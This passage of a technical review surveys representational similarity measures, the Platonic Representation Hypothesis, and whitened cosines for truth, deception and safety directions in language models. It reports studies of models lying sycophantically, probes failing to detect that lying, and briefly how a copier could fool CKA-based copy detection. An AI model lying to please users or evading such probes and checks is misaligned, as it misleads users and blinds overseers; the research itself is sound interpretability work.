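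These checks take little computation, but removing outliers can remove the inputs we care about most. If both models respond strongly to requests for help with a crime, those requests may be the extreme points. Reporting the score with and without outliers is safer than deleting them by default.

Klabunde and colleagues list CKA's sensitivity to individual inputs as an open problem, particularly if courts use similarity scores to decide whether one company copied another's model. A copier could add a large shift to one layer's representations of a few inputs, then adjust the next layer so that the shift doesn't affect its output. The copy would behave like the original, but its CKA with the original could be much lower.

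## Are large models converging, or does the test data make it look so?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that different models represent the same thing. It argues that neural networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different data, for different tasks, or on images rather than text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world, and more capable models recover more of that world.

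The claim that large models are converging has weaker and stronger versions. Vision and language models might agree only on broad categories, such as which inputs are about sport. They might also agree on fine distinctions within a category, or even on the distances between inputs.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues expect models to converge partly because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks at once than for a single task. They add that larger models are more likely to find the best representation and that training favors simple solutions.

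They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events produce the same ones. Some models learn by predicting which observations occur close together in time. In this world, the dot product of such a model's representations of observations $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

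where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that both occur within a short window. An image and its caption always occur together, so these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. A vision model and a language model would therefore arrive at the same table of similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't strictly hold for them. No description conveys everything about seeing a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech.

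For their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They computed the mutual nearest-neighbor score with ten neighbors and reported the highest score over all pairs of layers for each pair of models. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten, compared with 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

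The choice of images and captions may also affect alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain it fully.

### Comparing scores with shuffled captions

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons, unrelated to what the models have learned, why larger models can get higher similarity scores. Their layers are wider, which biases CKA upward when the sample is small. They also have more layers, so the highest score is taken from more layer pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 144. Both effects could make scores rise with model size even if the models had nothing in common.

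Their remedy, null calibration, estimates how high the score would be if the images and captions were unrelated:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Using the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step, for example 200 times.
4. Sort the 201 results, including $T$, from lowest to highest. At the usual 5% level, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st.
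5. Report
$$T_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Shuffling changes only which caption goes with which image, so the threshold reflects the width and depth of the actual models. If $T$ is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.17 when $\tau$ is 0.40 and 0.44 when $\tau$ is 0.10.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original experiment. The correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

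This weakens the claim that the overall geometry is converging, although a correlation of 0.45 is consistent with a modest trend. It hardly affects the original experiment. Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA, and they used neighbors instead because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

Two models that receive the same inputs can also easily score higher than they would on shuffled data. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks would pass a shuffling test too, because they preserve similarities among the sentences they receive. Training may have replaced this initial similarity with a learned one, so the similarity of trained models doesn't necessarily come from their architecture.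 But high similarity between two language models is poor evidence of a shared model of reality unless we also know how untrained versions score.

### Do models agree on details or only on categories?

Shuffling the captions means that an image's caption no longer describes that image, and usually doesn't describe the same kind of scene either. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* by giving every image the caption of a different but similar image. For example, a photograph of one skiing scene might get the caption of another.

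They first compared a vision model with a language model on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. CKA was 0.66 when every image was paired with a similar image's caption, but only 0.46 when 80% of the images kept their own captions and the rest got random ones. Two independent annotators both judged an estimated 61% of the captions from similar images to be wrong. CKA is insensitive to these errors because it averages over all pairs of items, and most pairs are unrelated. Pairs in which one caption was among the other's ten nearest neighbors made up 1.7% of all pairs and contributed 0.26% of the score.

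Neighbor overlap was also insensitive to the substitution. Weng and colleagues measured it over the 50 nearest neighbors in 22 models that match images with text. After the substitution, overlap kept about three quarters of its lead over random pairings, while the models' success at ranking the assigned caption first kept only about a tenth. Two models can therefore score far above random pairings because both separate skiing from cooking, even if they differ in how they distinguish one skiing scene from another.

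Enlarging the pool of candidate neighbors tests agreement on details more directly. In a pool of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a car may be whatever other vehicle is available. In a pool of a million, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbors in larger pools. These are the scores for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

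| Pool | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbors | Overlap of nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million web pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The source of the pairs changed along with the size of the pool, but overlap also fell when Koepke and colleagues used only Wikipedia to enlarge the pool to a million. Models of the same modality scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared with each other in the enlarged pools, so overlap doesn't have to collapse as a pool grows.

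The score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million, so the representations of vision and language models are far more alike than chance would produce, even at this scale. But two identical representations would score 1 in a pool of any size, so the result weakens the claim that the models are close to a common representation.

When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the pool as neighbors, the score stayed stable as the pool grew. In the pool of a million, the trend with capability disappeared for the ten nearest neighbors but returned for the nearest 1%. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that Huh and colleagues measured, and that Gröger and colleagues called local, is agreement on broad categories. These results support convergence at that level but not on finer distinctions.

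Poor captions don't explain the drop. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write a description of about 500 words for each of the million Wikipedia images. Overlap was higher with these descriptions, but it still fell as the pool grew.

They also tested which parts of the representations were shared, using ImageNet pictures with 500-word captions. They kept only the highest-variance principal components of each model and computed RSA, here the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances. RSA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The remaining components carried more than noise, because adding them brought each model's distances closer to those of its full representation. CKA barely changed, since the top three components already had 80% of its weight. Language models' agreement with DINOv2 was 83% to 92% as high as the agreement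 between vision models under CKA, but only 51% to 58% as high under RSA.

### Neighbors and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbor overlap, which is local and ignores exact distances, with measures such as CKA, which are global and depend on exact distances. Either difference could explain why only neighbor overlap kept its trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of 1,023 links that connects all 1,024 items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

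After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbor overlap was 0.968 across the 204 model pairs. You and colleagues conclude that the pattern of which items are near each other converges globally as well as locally. But the measure is partly local, because the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of it. The two scores would therefore be related even if models agreed only about close neighbors.

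You and colleagues then required the distances to match. They gave each shared neighbor or link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_A - \log d_B\rvert}{t}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two models' distances, after rescaling, and a smaller $t$ is stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at $t = 1$, 0.39 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.00007 at $t = 0.01$. At $t = 0.1$, neighbor overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. At $t = 0.01$, both kept about 6%.

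The weights can only lower the score, so some loss was inevitable. The trend with capability also flattened for both neighbors and trees, which is more informative. This supports the view that models are converging on which items are related, but weakens the claim that they are converging on the distances between those items.

Some evidence supports a stronger form of the hypothesis when the items are words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) represents each word by the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. For image classifiers, it uses the direction that favors a given class. The directions in vision and language models match approximately after a single rotation, which would preserve distances. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to part of an image's representation in a vision-language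 model also changes which object that model reports there, so the match can affect behavior. These results don't conflict with the low overlap in large pools, because a set of words leaves out most of the detail that distinguishes one photograph from another.

### Do newer models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones. They fitted a line to the models from the original study and checked whether it predicted the alignment of stronger models. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average alignment, because alignment had leveled off. With two measures closer to text prediction, the line still explained 30% and 49% of the variation in alignment.

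Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute the weaker trend to the captions. They tested 21 language models on several sets of 1,024 captioned images, again using the ten nearest neighbors. This is how strongly alignment with the vision model DINOv3 correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation |
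|---|---|
| CC3M (short, machine-written) | 0.26 |
| WIT (the original Wikipedia captions) | 0.46 |
| DOCCI (long, detailed, human-written) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to 10% of their length | 0.59 |

The result for shortened captions suggests that length isn't what matters most. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. But DOCCI also contains different images from the other two sets, and with only 21 models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could be due to chance. The correlation covers older and newer models together, so it could be high even if alignment has leveled off among the newest.

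On DOCCI, alignment correlated with accuracy on the science questions in ARC (0.73), but not significantly with accuracy on the math problems in GSM8K. These findings support convergence in knowledge about the visible world, measured over the nearest 1% of neighbors, more than convergence in all capabilities.

The direction of such a trend can also depend on the dataset. Among Weng and colleagues' 22 image-text models, those with higher neighbor overlap tended to be worse at finding the right caption on COCO (rank correlation −0.19) but better on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs (0.32). These models were trained on matched images and text, so the result doesn't directly test the hypothesis, but it adds to Ciernik and colleagues' finding that similarity predicts performance on only some datasets.

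### Noise from using a single caption

Two people who describe the same photograph may mention different things, so using a single caption can make a language model's agreement with a vision model look lower than it would with a more complete description. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) found that averaging a language model's representations of several captions of the same image improves alignment, with little further gain after about ten captions.

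Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, estimates how much of a low score comes from this noise. Let $B$ be the covariance matrix of a model's average representation of each scene, and let $W$ be the average covariance among its representations of different captions of the same scene. The model's reliability is

$$R = \frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W\rVert_F},$$

which is 1 if it represents all captions of a scene identically. If the noise in the images and captions is unrelated, linear CKA equals the CKA between the average representations multiplied by the reliability of each model. Dividing by the two reliabilities gives a corrected score.

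Kutlu compared 16 language models with DINOv2 on COCO photographs and on MSR-VTT, a set of short videos with about 20 captions each. These are five of the models:

| Language model | COCO, raw CKA | COCO, text reliability | COCO, corrected | MSR-VTT, raw CKA | MSR-VTT, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 (22 million parameters) | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.548 |
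| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.546 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.110 | 0.234 | 0.469 | 0.026 | 0.137 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.350 |

MiniLM-L6, a small model trained to give similar sentences similar representations, has the highest raw score on both datasets but falls behind both Pythia models after correction. In the Pythia family, raw alignment falls as models grow, but corrected alignment rises slightly on COCO and is roughly flat on MSR-VTT. In the BLOOM family, alignment rises with model size both before and after correction, but about two thirds of the rise on COCO comes from greater reliability. The correction therefore supports the claim that vision and language models already agree substantially, but it makes a raw trend with size weaker evidence for or against convergence.

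Kutlu tested the method on MSR-VTT by using two captions per video to predict the alignment that averages of 6, 12 and 18 other captions would give. The average error was at most 0.004. A similar test on COCO was less precise and missed the accuracy target set in advance. The correction also can't restore details that nobody mentions, because it treats whatever captions of a scene have in common as the scene itself.

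This explains why extra captions can raise or lower alignment. Averaging them can raise alignment by reducing noise. But when Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 captions per image as separate items, neighbor overlap fell because each extra caption was another candidate for the same limited number of neighbor slots.

Caption noise also affects how cross-modality scores compare with same-modality scores. Two language models can receive the same caption, with the same wording and omissions, whereas a vision model and a language model never receive the same input. Across 120 pairs of language models on COCO, Kutlu found a median CKA of 0.574 when both models received the same caption and 0.193 when they received different captions of the same image. Part of the gap between same-modality and cross-modality scores may therefore come from shared inputs.

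On COCO photographs, correcting for caption noise nearly closed the gap between the language model Pythia-6.9B, which scored 0.672 for similarity to DINOv2, and the most similar vision model from another family, which scored 0.679. On MSR-VTT videos, a clear gap remained, with corresponding scores of 0.546 and 0.684.

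## When do two directions in activation space stand for the same concept?

Safety researchers often want to compare a single concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a model is about to refuse a request, rather than a whole layer. They usually represent the concept as a direction, a vector with one entry per neuron. They check whether two directions stand for the same concept by computing the cosine between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

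Some directions are readouts and others are displacements. A probe is a readout. It has weights $w$ and maps an activation vector $h$ to the number $w^\top h$, which might be high for true statements and low for false ones. A displacement is a vector that we add to the activations, for example to make a model refuse more often. We often compute one by subtracting the average activation over compliant answers from the average over refusals. Software stores both in the same format, so they are easy to treat as interchangeable.

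### Why the plain cosine depends on coordinates

Suppose we double the activations of one neuron and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it. The network still computes the same function. More generally, we can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $D$ if the next layer's weights undo it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a displacement $u$ then becomes $Du$, but a readout $w$ has to become $D^{-\top}w$ to keep giving the same outputs.

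The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If they are displacements, doubling the first neuron's activations changes them to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. If they are readouts, the same doubling changes them to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which have a cosine of −0.6.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made changes of this kind to trained networks and confirmed that their predictions stayed the same. The cosine between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average in a network that classified handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in one trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, inputs kept roughly eight of their ten nearest neighbors. The size of these effects depends on which matrices Cain chose, so it doesn't show how misleading a typical cosine is.

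Yao and colleagues accept that we can study the geometry of one trained model's weights, but they argue that a more general claim requires evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs. Their argument addresses the possible objection that a trained model's coordinates aren't arbitrary because it has only one set of weights.

The freedom to change coordinates also varies within a model. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another from the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. At least in ordinary attention, we can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and cancel it in the keys without changing their dot products. A method that drops tokens from memory based on cosines between their keys could therefore drop different tokens in two models that compute the same function. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, the running vector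 to which each layer adds its output, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

### A cosine that equals a correlation

For readouts, we can avoid the problem by comparing what they output. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector over the reference distribution and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The covariance of the outputs of two readouts $w$ and $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top(h-\mu)\,(h-\mu)^\top v\big] = w^\top\Sigma v.$$

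Setting $v = w$ gives the variance of one readout's output, $w^\top\Sigma w$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(w,v) = \frac{w^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}} = \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top h,\; v^\top h\big).$$

This is the cosine formula with $\Sigma$ inserted into each dot product, and it equals the correlation between the two readouts' outputs over the reference distribution. It depends on the inputs but not on the coordinates, because changing coordinates leaves the outputs the same.

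For example, let $w = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$, and suppose the two neurons are uncorrelated. If their variances are 9 and 1, the covariance of the readouts is $9 - 1 = 8$ and each readout has variance $9 + 1 = 10$, so the cosine is 0.8. It is high because both readouts mostly follow the first neuron. If the variances are 1 and 9, both mostly follow the second neuron, but with opposite signs, and the cosine is −0.8.

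| Variances of the two neurons | Plain cosine | Cosine with $\Sigma$ | Cosine with $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1, 9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

### Why displacements need the inverse

The last column uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, which suits displacements because it measures each one relative to how much the activations normally vary. With variances 9 and 1, adding (1, 1) moves the first neuron by a third of a standard deviation and the second by a full one. Adding (1, −1) moves the first neuron by the same amount but the second by a full standard deviation in the opposite direction, so the two displacements are mostly opposed.

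Both versions go by the name "whitened cosine", so it is worth checking which one a paper uses. Using the wrong one can be worse than not whitening at all. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the difference between readouts and displacements with the features "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on it, suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe for "cat" has to ignore "happy", so its weights are (1, −1), and a probe for "happy" that ignores "cat" has weights (0, 1). If the two features vary independently with variance 1, the cosines are:

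| | Plain | With $\Sigma$ | With $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for "cat" and "happy" | −0.71 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Displacements for "cat" and "happy" | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0 |

The features are unrelated in these texts, and only the matching version gives 0 in each row.

If the two features instead have a correlation of 0.5, the correct cosine rises to 0.5 for the probes but falls to −0.5 for the displacements. The displacement cosine is negative because, in texts where "cat" and "happy" tend to occur together, adding both is a less unusual change than adding two unrelated features. A negative cosine between displacements therefore doesn't show that two concepts conflict.

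Whitening the activations, as CCA does, gives the same result as using $\Sigma^{-1}$ for displacements. Cain describes whitening as choosing coordinates in which the activations vary equally in every direction. But they vary equally only over the data used to compute $\Sigma$, so another dataset would give different coordinates.

### Do truth probes find the same direction?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models have one direction for truth or several. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using ten datasets. Five contained true and false statements of different types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The others covered kinds of dishonesty, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test.

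They tested each probe on the other datasets and measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). They then compared the AUROC with the cosine between that probe and one trained on the test dataset. In a linear fit, the cosine computed with $\Sigma$ from the test data explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), while the plain cosine explained 56%. The plain cosine was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, even though some of these probes transferred almost perfectly. For example, the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

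The plain cosine does badly because the activations vary mainly in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions and still give similar outputs.

A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explains why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average outputs for the two classes, divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common and the outputs within each class are normally distributed, then

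$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula holds when the probe trained on the test domain separates the classes almost perfectly. At $s = 1$, the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45. At $s = 2$, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

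The expression $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is also the correlation between a probe's output and the true label. If the reference probe is almost perfect, its output is nearly a copy of the label, so the cosine is nearly a second measure of the other probe's accuracy, which makes an $R^2$ of 0.98 less surprising. The method also needs labeled examples from the test domain, and we could use those to measure the probe's accuracy directly. The result is more useful as a warning that a plain cosine near zero is poor evidence that a model has separate notions of truth.

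Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found the same pattern in three models and 24 datasets, which also covered gender classification and general language tasks. $R^2$ was above 0.93 in every condition, while for the plain cosine it fell as low as 0.06. When the researchers ignored correlations between neurons and kept only each neuron's variance, $R^2$ on the general language tasks dropped from 0.94 to 0.002. The relationship was also weaker with difference-of-means directions as probes (0.79), as we would expect if those directions work better as displacements.

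The result depends on the dataset used to compute $\Sigma$. For example, comparing a definitional probe with a sycophancy probe may give one number when $\Sigma$ comes from definitional statements and another when it comes from sycophantic answers. The two probes can therefore count as the same truth direction on one dataset but not on the other.

### Sycophantic lying

Probes trained on the five types of statement did little better than guessing on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked again after a supposed expert had stated an answer, and counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. The model might sometimes have been persuaded, in which case a truth probe would be right not to flag the new answer. But the results were similar when they included only questions the model had originally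 answered correctly, or only those it had answered with high confidence.

A single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on all of them, including sycophantic lying. The poor transfer therefore shows that training on ordinary statements doesn't find a truth direction that covers sycophancy, not that the model lacks one. Two factual probes can have a high cosine, computed over factual statements, and still fail as lie detectors on a kind of lie that neither dataset contains.

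The researchers also compared base models with the chat models trained from them. They trained probes on four of the statement types and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The cosine between the sycophancy probe and the other truth probes was also lower in the chat models. The researchers suggest that this change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the change in geometry causes the behavior. In two Qwen models, the drop in similarity appeared only when they penalized large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on how they trained the probes.

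A direction that detects a concept well may also be a poor one to add to a model's activations. When the researchers added truth directions to the activations of Llama-8B, most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction reduced it. They suggest that the model may not use the general direction. Another possible reason is that all these directions came from classifiers, and a classifier's weights needn't be the right vector to add.

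### A covariance matrix from 600 prompts

Fine-tuning a model on harmless reasoning problems can make it comply with harmful requests more often. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw the rate of harmful responses rise from 10% to 20% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13% to 25% in Qwen2.5-7B. To find out why, they computed a reasoning direction and a safety direction at each layer, each as a difference of means. The reasoning direction pointed from incorrect solutions to correct ones, and the safety direction pointed from complying with harmful requests to refusing them.

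They compared the two using $\Sigma^{-1}$, which suits displacements, and estimated the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from 300 harmful and 300 ordinary prompts. The cosine was negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 in the larger one. It averaged about −0.13 in the layers where they first tried to prevent the damage, and reached −0.75 near the end of the larger model. They conclude that better reasoning moves activations away from safe behavior.

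Another mix of prompts could change the size of this cosine or even its sign. If a share $\pi$ of the prompts is harmful, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \pi\,\Sigma_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\pi)\,\Sigma_{\text{ordinary}} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and ordinary prompts. The last term is largest for an even mix. It adds variance along $\delta$, so the inverse gives less weight to whatever distinguishes harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

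Suppose two neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within both harmful and harmless prompts, and harmful prompts raise the first neuron's activation by 6. For the displacements (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), the cosine is 0.32 with no harmful prompts, 0.18 when 1% are harmful and −0.64 when half are. It changes sign when about 3% are harmful. Zhu and colleagues' result might not reverse, but their cosines would be easy to recompute with other mixes of prompts.

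The 600 prompts are also too few to measure variance in every direction. They can vary in at most 599 directions, while the models have 2,048 and 3,584 neurons per layer. To make $\Sigma$ invertible, the researchers added 0.001 to the variance in every direction. A direction in which the prompts don't vary therefore gets a weight of 1,000 in $\Sigma^{-1}$, compared with about 1 for a direction with variance 1. Since the reasoning and safety directions came from other texts, directions in which the prompts don't vary could contribute much of the cosine. Comparing probes using $\Sigma$ itself avoids this problem, because directions with no variance get no weight.

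Their other measurements support the explanation better for one model than for the other. After fine-tuning, the larger model's activations moved against the safety direction in all the layers of interest. The smaller model's activations moved with it in some layers and against it in others, and the average was close to zero. Penalizing movement along the safety direction during fine-tuning restored safety in both models, though the smaller one needed the penalty in more layers. This is good evidence that the safety direction matters, but weaker evidence about the cosine, because the penalty uses the plain dot product with the safety direction, which can differ in sign from the whitened dot product.

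### Do two attention heads read the same information?

The same idea works for weight matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) studies a small language model in which several attention heads attend to the previous token, and examines whether these heads copy the same information from it. Each head multiplies the earlier token's activations by a matrix $W$. The paper compares these matrices after weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it, because two heads might differ mainly in how they treat directions that the activations rarely use.

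Written in terms of $\Sigma$, their similarity between what heads $a$ and $b$ read is

$$\frac{\lVert W_a\Sigma W_b^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_a\Sigma W_a^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert W_b\Sigma W_b^\top\rVert_F}.$$

This equals the linear CKA between the vectors $W_a h$ and $W_b h$ that the two heads extract. If each matrix had a single row, it would be the square of $\cos_\Sigma$.

Even unrelated heads can score above zero on this measure. For random matrices of this size, the expected similarity is 0.14 without weighting, and weighting can raise it because the activations vary mostly in a few directions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the heads with random matrices weighted by the same data. The similarity in what the heads read was close to or slightly below this baseline, which weakly suggests that they copy different information.

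They could also restrict the data to a particular kind of token. One component of the model responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and matters on 16% of tokens. On those tokens, the heads again read from fairly different directions, but wrote to directions that were somewhat more similar than expected by chance. Filtering the data this way tests whether two heads do the same thing at punctuation, rather than whether they do the same thing in general.

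### Taking the vocabulary as the reference

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses a model's vocabulary in place of a set of prompts. At its last step, a language model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next token. The probability of token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. If we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix and every text vector by that matrix's inverse transpose, the probabilities stay the same but the cosines between vectors can change. The training objective therefore doesn't determine which cosine to use.

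They propose choosing the cosine so that concepts that can vary freely have directions at right angles. For example, a word can be English or French whether it refers to a man or a woman. The direction from male to female comes from differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$. If we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this assumption, they derive an inner product that, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, amounts to whitening with the covariance matrix $\Sigma_\gamma$ of the token vectors:

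$$\langle u, u'\rangle = u^\top\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}u'.$$

The reference distribution here counts every token in the vocabulary once, so a rare word fragment has as much influence as "the". Park and colleagues note that their assumption might fail for words drawn from ordinary text, where language and gender could be correlated. Weighting tokens by how often they occur would give a different $\Sigma_\gamma$ and different angles.

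The same two vectors can also have a different cosine. The difference between the token vectors for "queen" and "king" is a displacement among tokens, so the inverse covariance is appropriate. But the difference is also a readout of the text vector $\lambda(x)$, because their dot product determines the model's log-odds of "queen" over "king". To compare the gender and language directions as readouts, we should use the covariance of $\lambda(x)$ over actual texts. If French texts in the dataset are more often about men, the two readouts may be correlated even though Park and colleagues' inner product makes the directions orthogonal.

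Right angles between directions are weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the same whitening to groups of words and finds that joy and sadness come out nearly orthogonal, although we would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Categories made of random words also come out nearly orthogonal, and the same happens when the token vectors are random. In a space with $d$ dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. A cosine well above that would be more informative than one near zero.

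### Comparing directions in two models

The cosine between a direction in model A and a direction in model B has no clear meaning, even if the models have the same number of neurons, because their coordinates are unrelated. Yao and colleagues say that comparing directions across two models, or across two layers of one model, requires an explicit map between the two spaces.

Readouts are the easier case because we can compare their outputs directly, by running both models on the same inputs and computing the correlation between a readout in A and a readout in B. CCA searches for the readouts that maximize this correlation, but here we already have two readouts, such as deception probes, and only want to know how well they agree.

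To compare displacements, we have to estimate a map from A's activations to B's. One option is linear regression on shared inputs, which gives the matrix $M = \Sigma_{AB}^\top\Sigma_A^{-1}$. We can then compare $Mu$ with a displacement in B, using $\Sigma_B^{-1}$. But the regression doesn't determine where to send a direction in which A's activations didn't vary, and it can match different features that occur together, such as cats' ears in A and cats' tails in B. A more direct test is to add each displacement to its own model's activations and see whether the outputs change in the same way.

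Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues measured the angle between two directions within each of their base and chat models and then compared the angles, so they didn't need a map between the models. This comparison can show that sycophancy is closer to other kinds of falsehood in one model than in the other, but not that either direction stands for the same concept in both.

The correlation between two probes depends on how often the concept occurs. Suppose deception raises the output of each probe by 5, and each output also has independent noise with variance 1. The correlation is 0.86 if half the inputs are deceptive, but only about 0.002 if one input in 10,000 is.

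## When do two reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

A reward function scores what an agent does, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize its total score. Like a probe, a reward function turns an input into a number, so we can measure how well two reward functions agree by correlating their outputs over a reference distribution. But training an agent on a reward function changes how often different inputs occur, so a correlation measured before training may not hold afterward.

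A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition, which consists of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, and the next state $s'$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where the discount $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count less.

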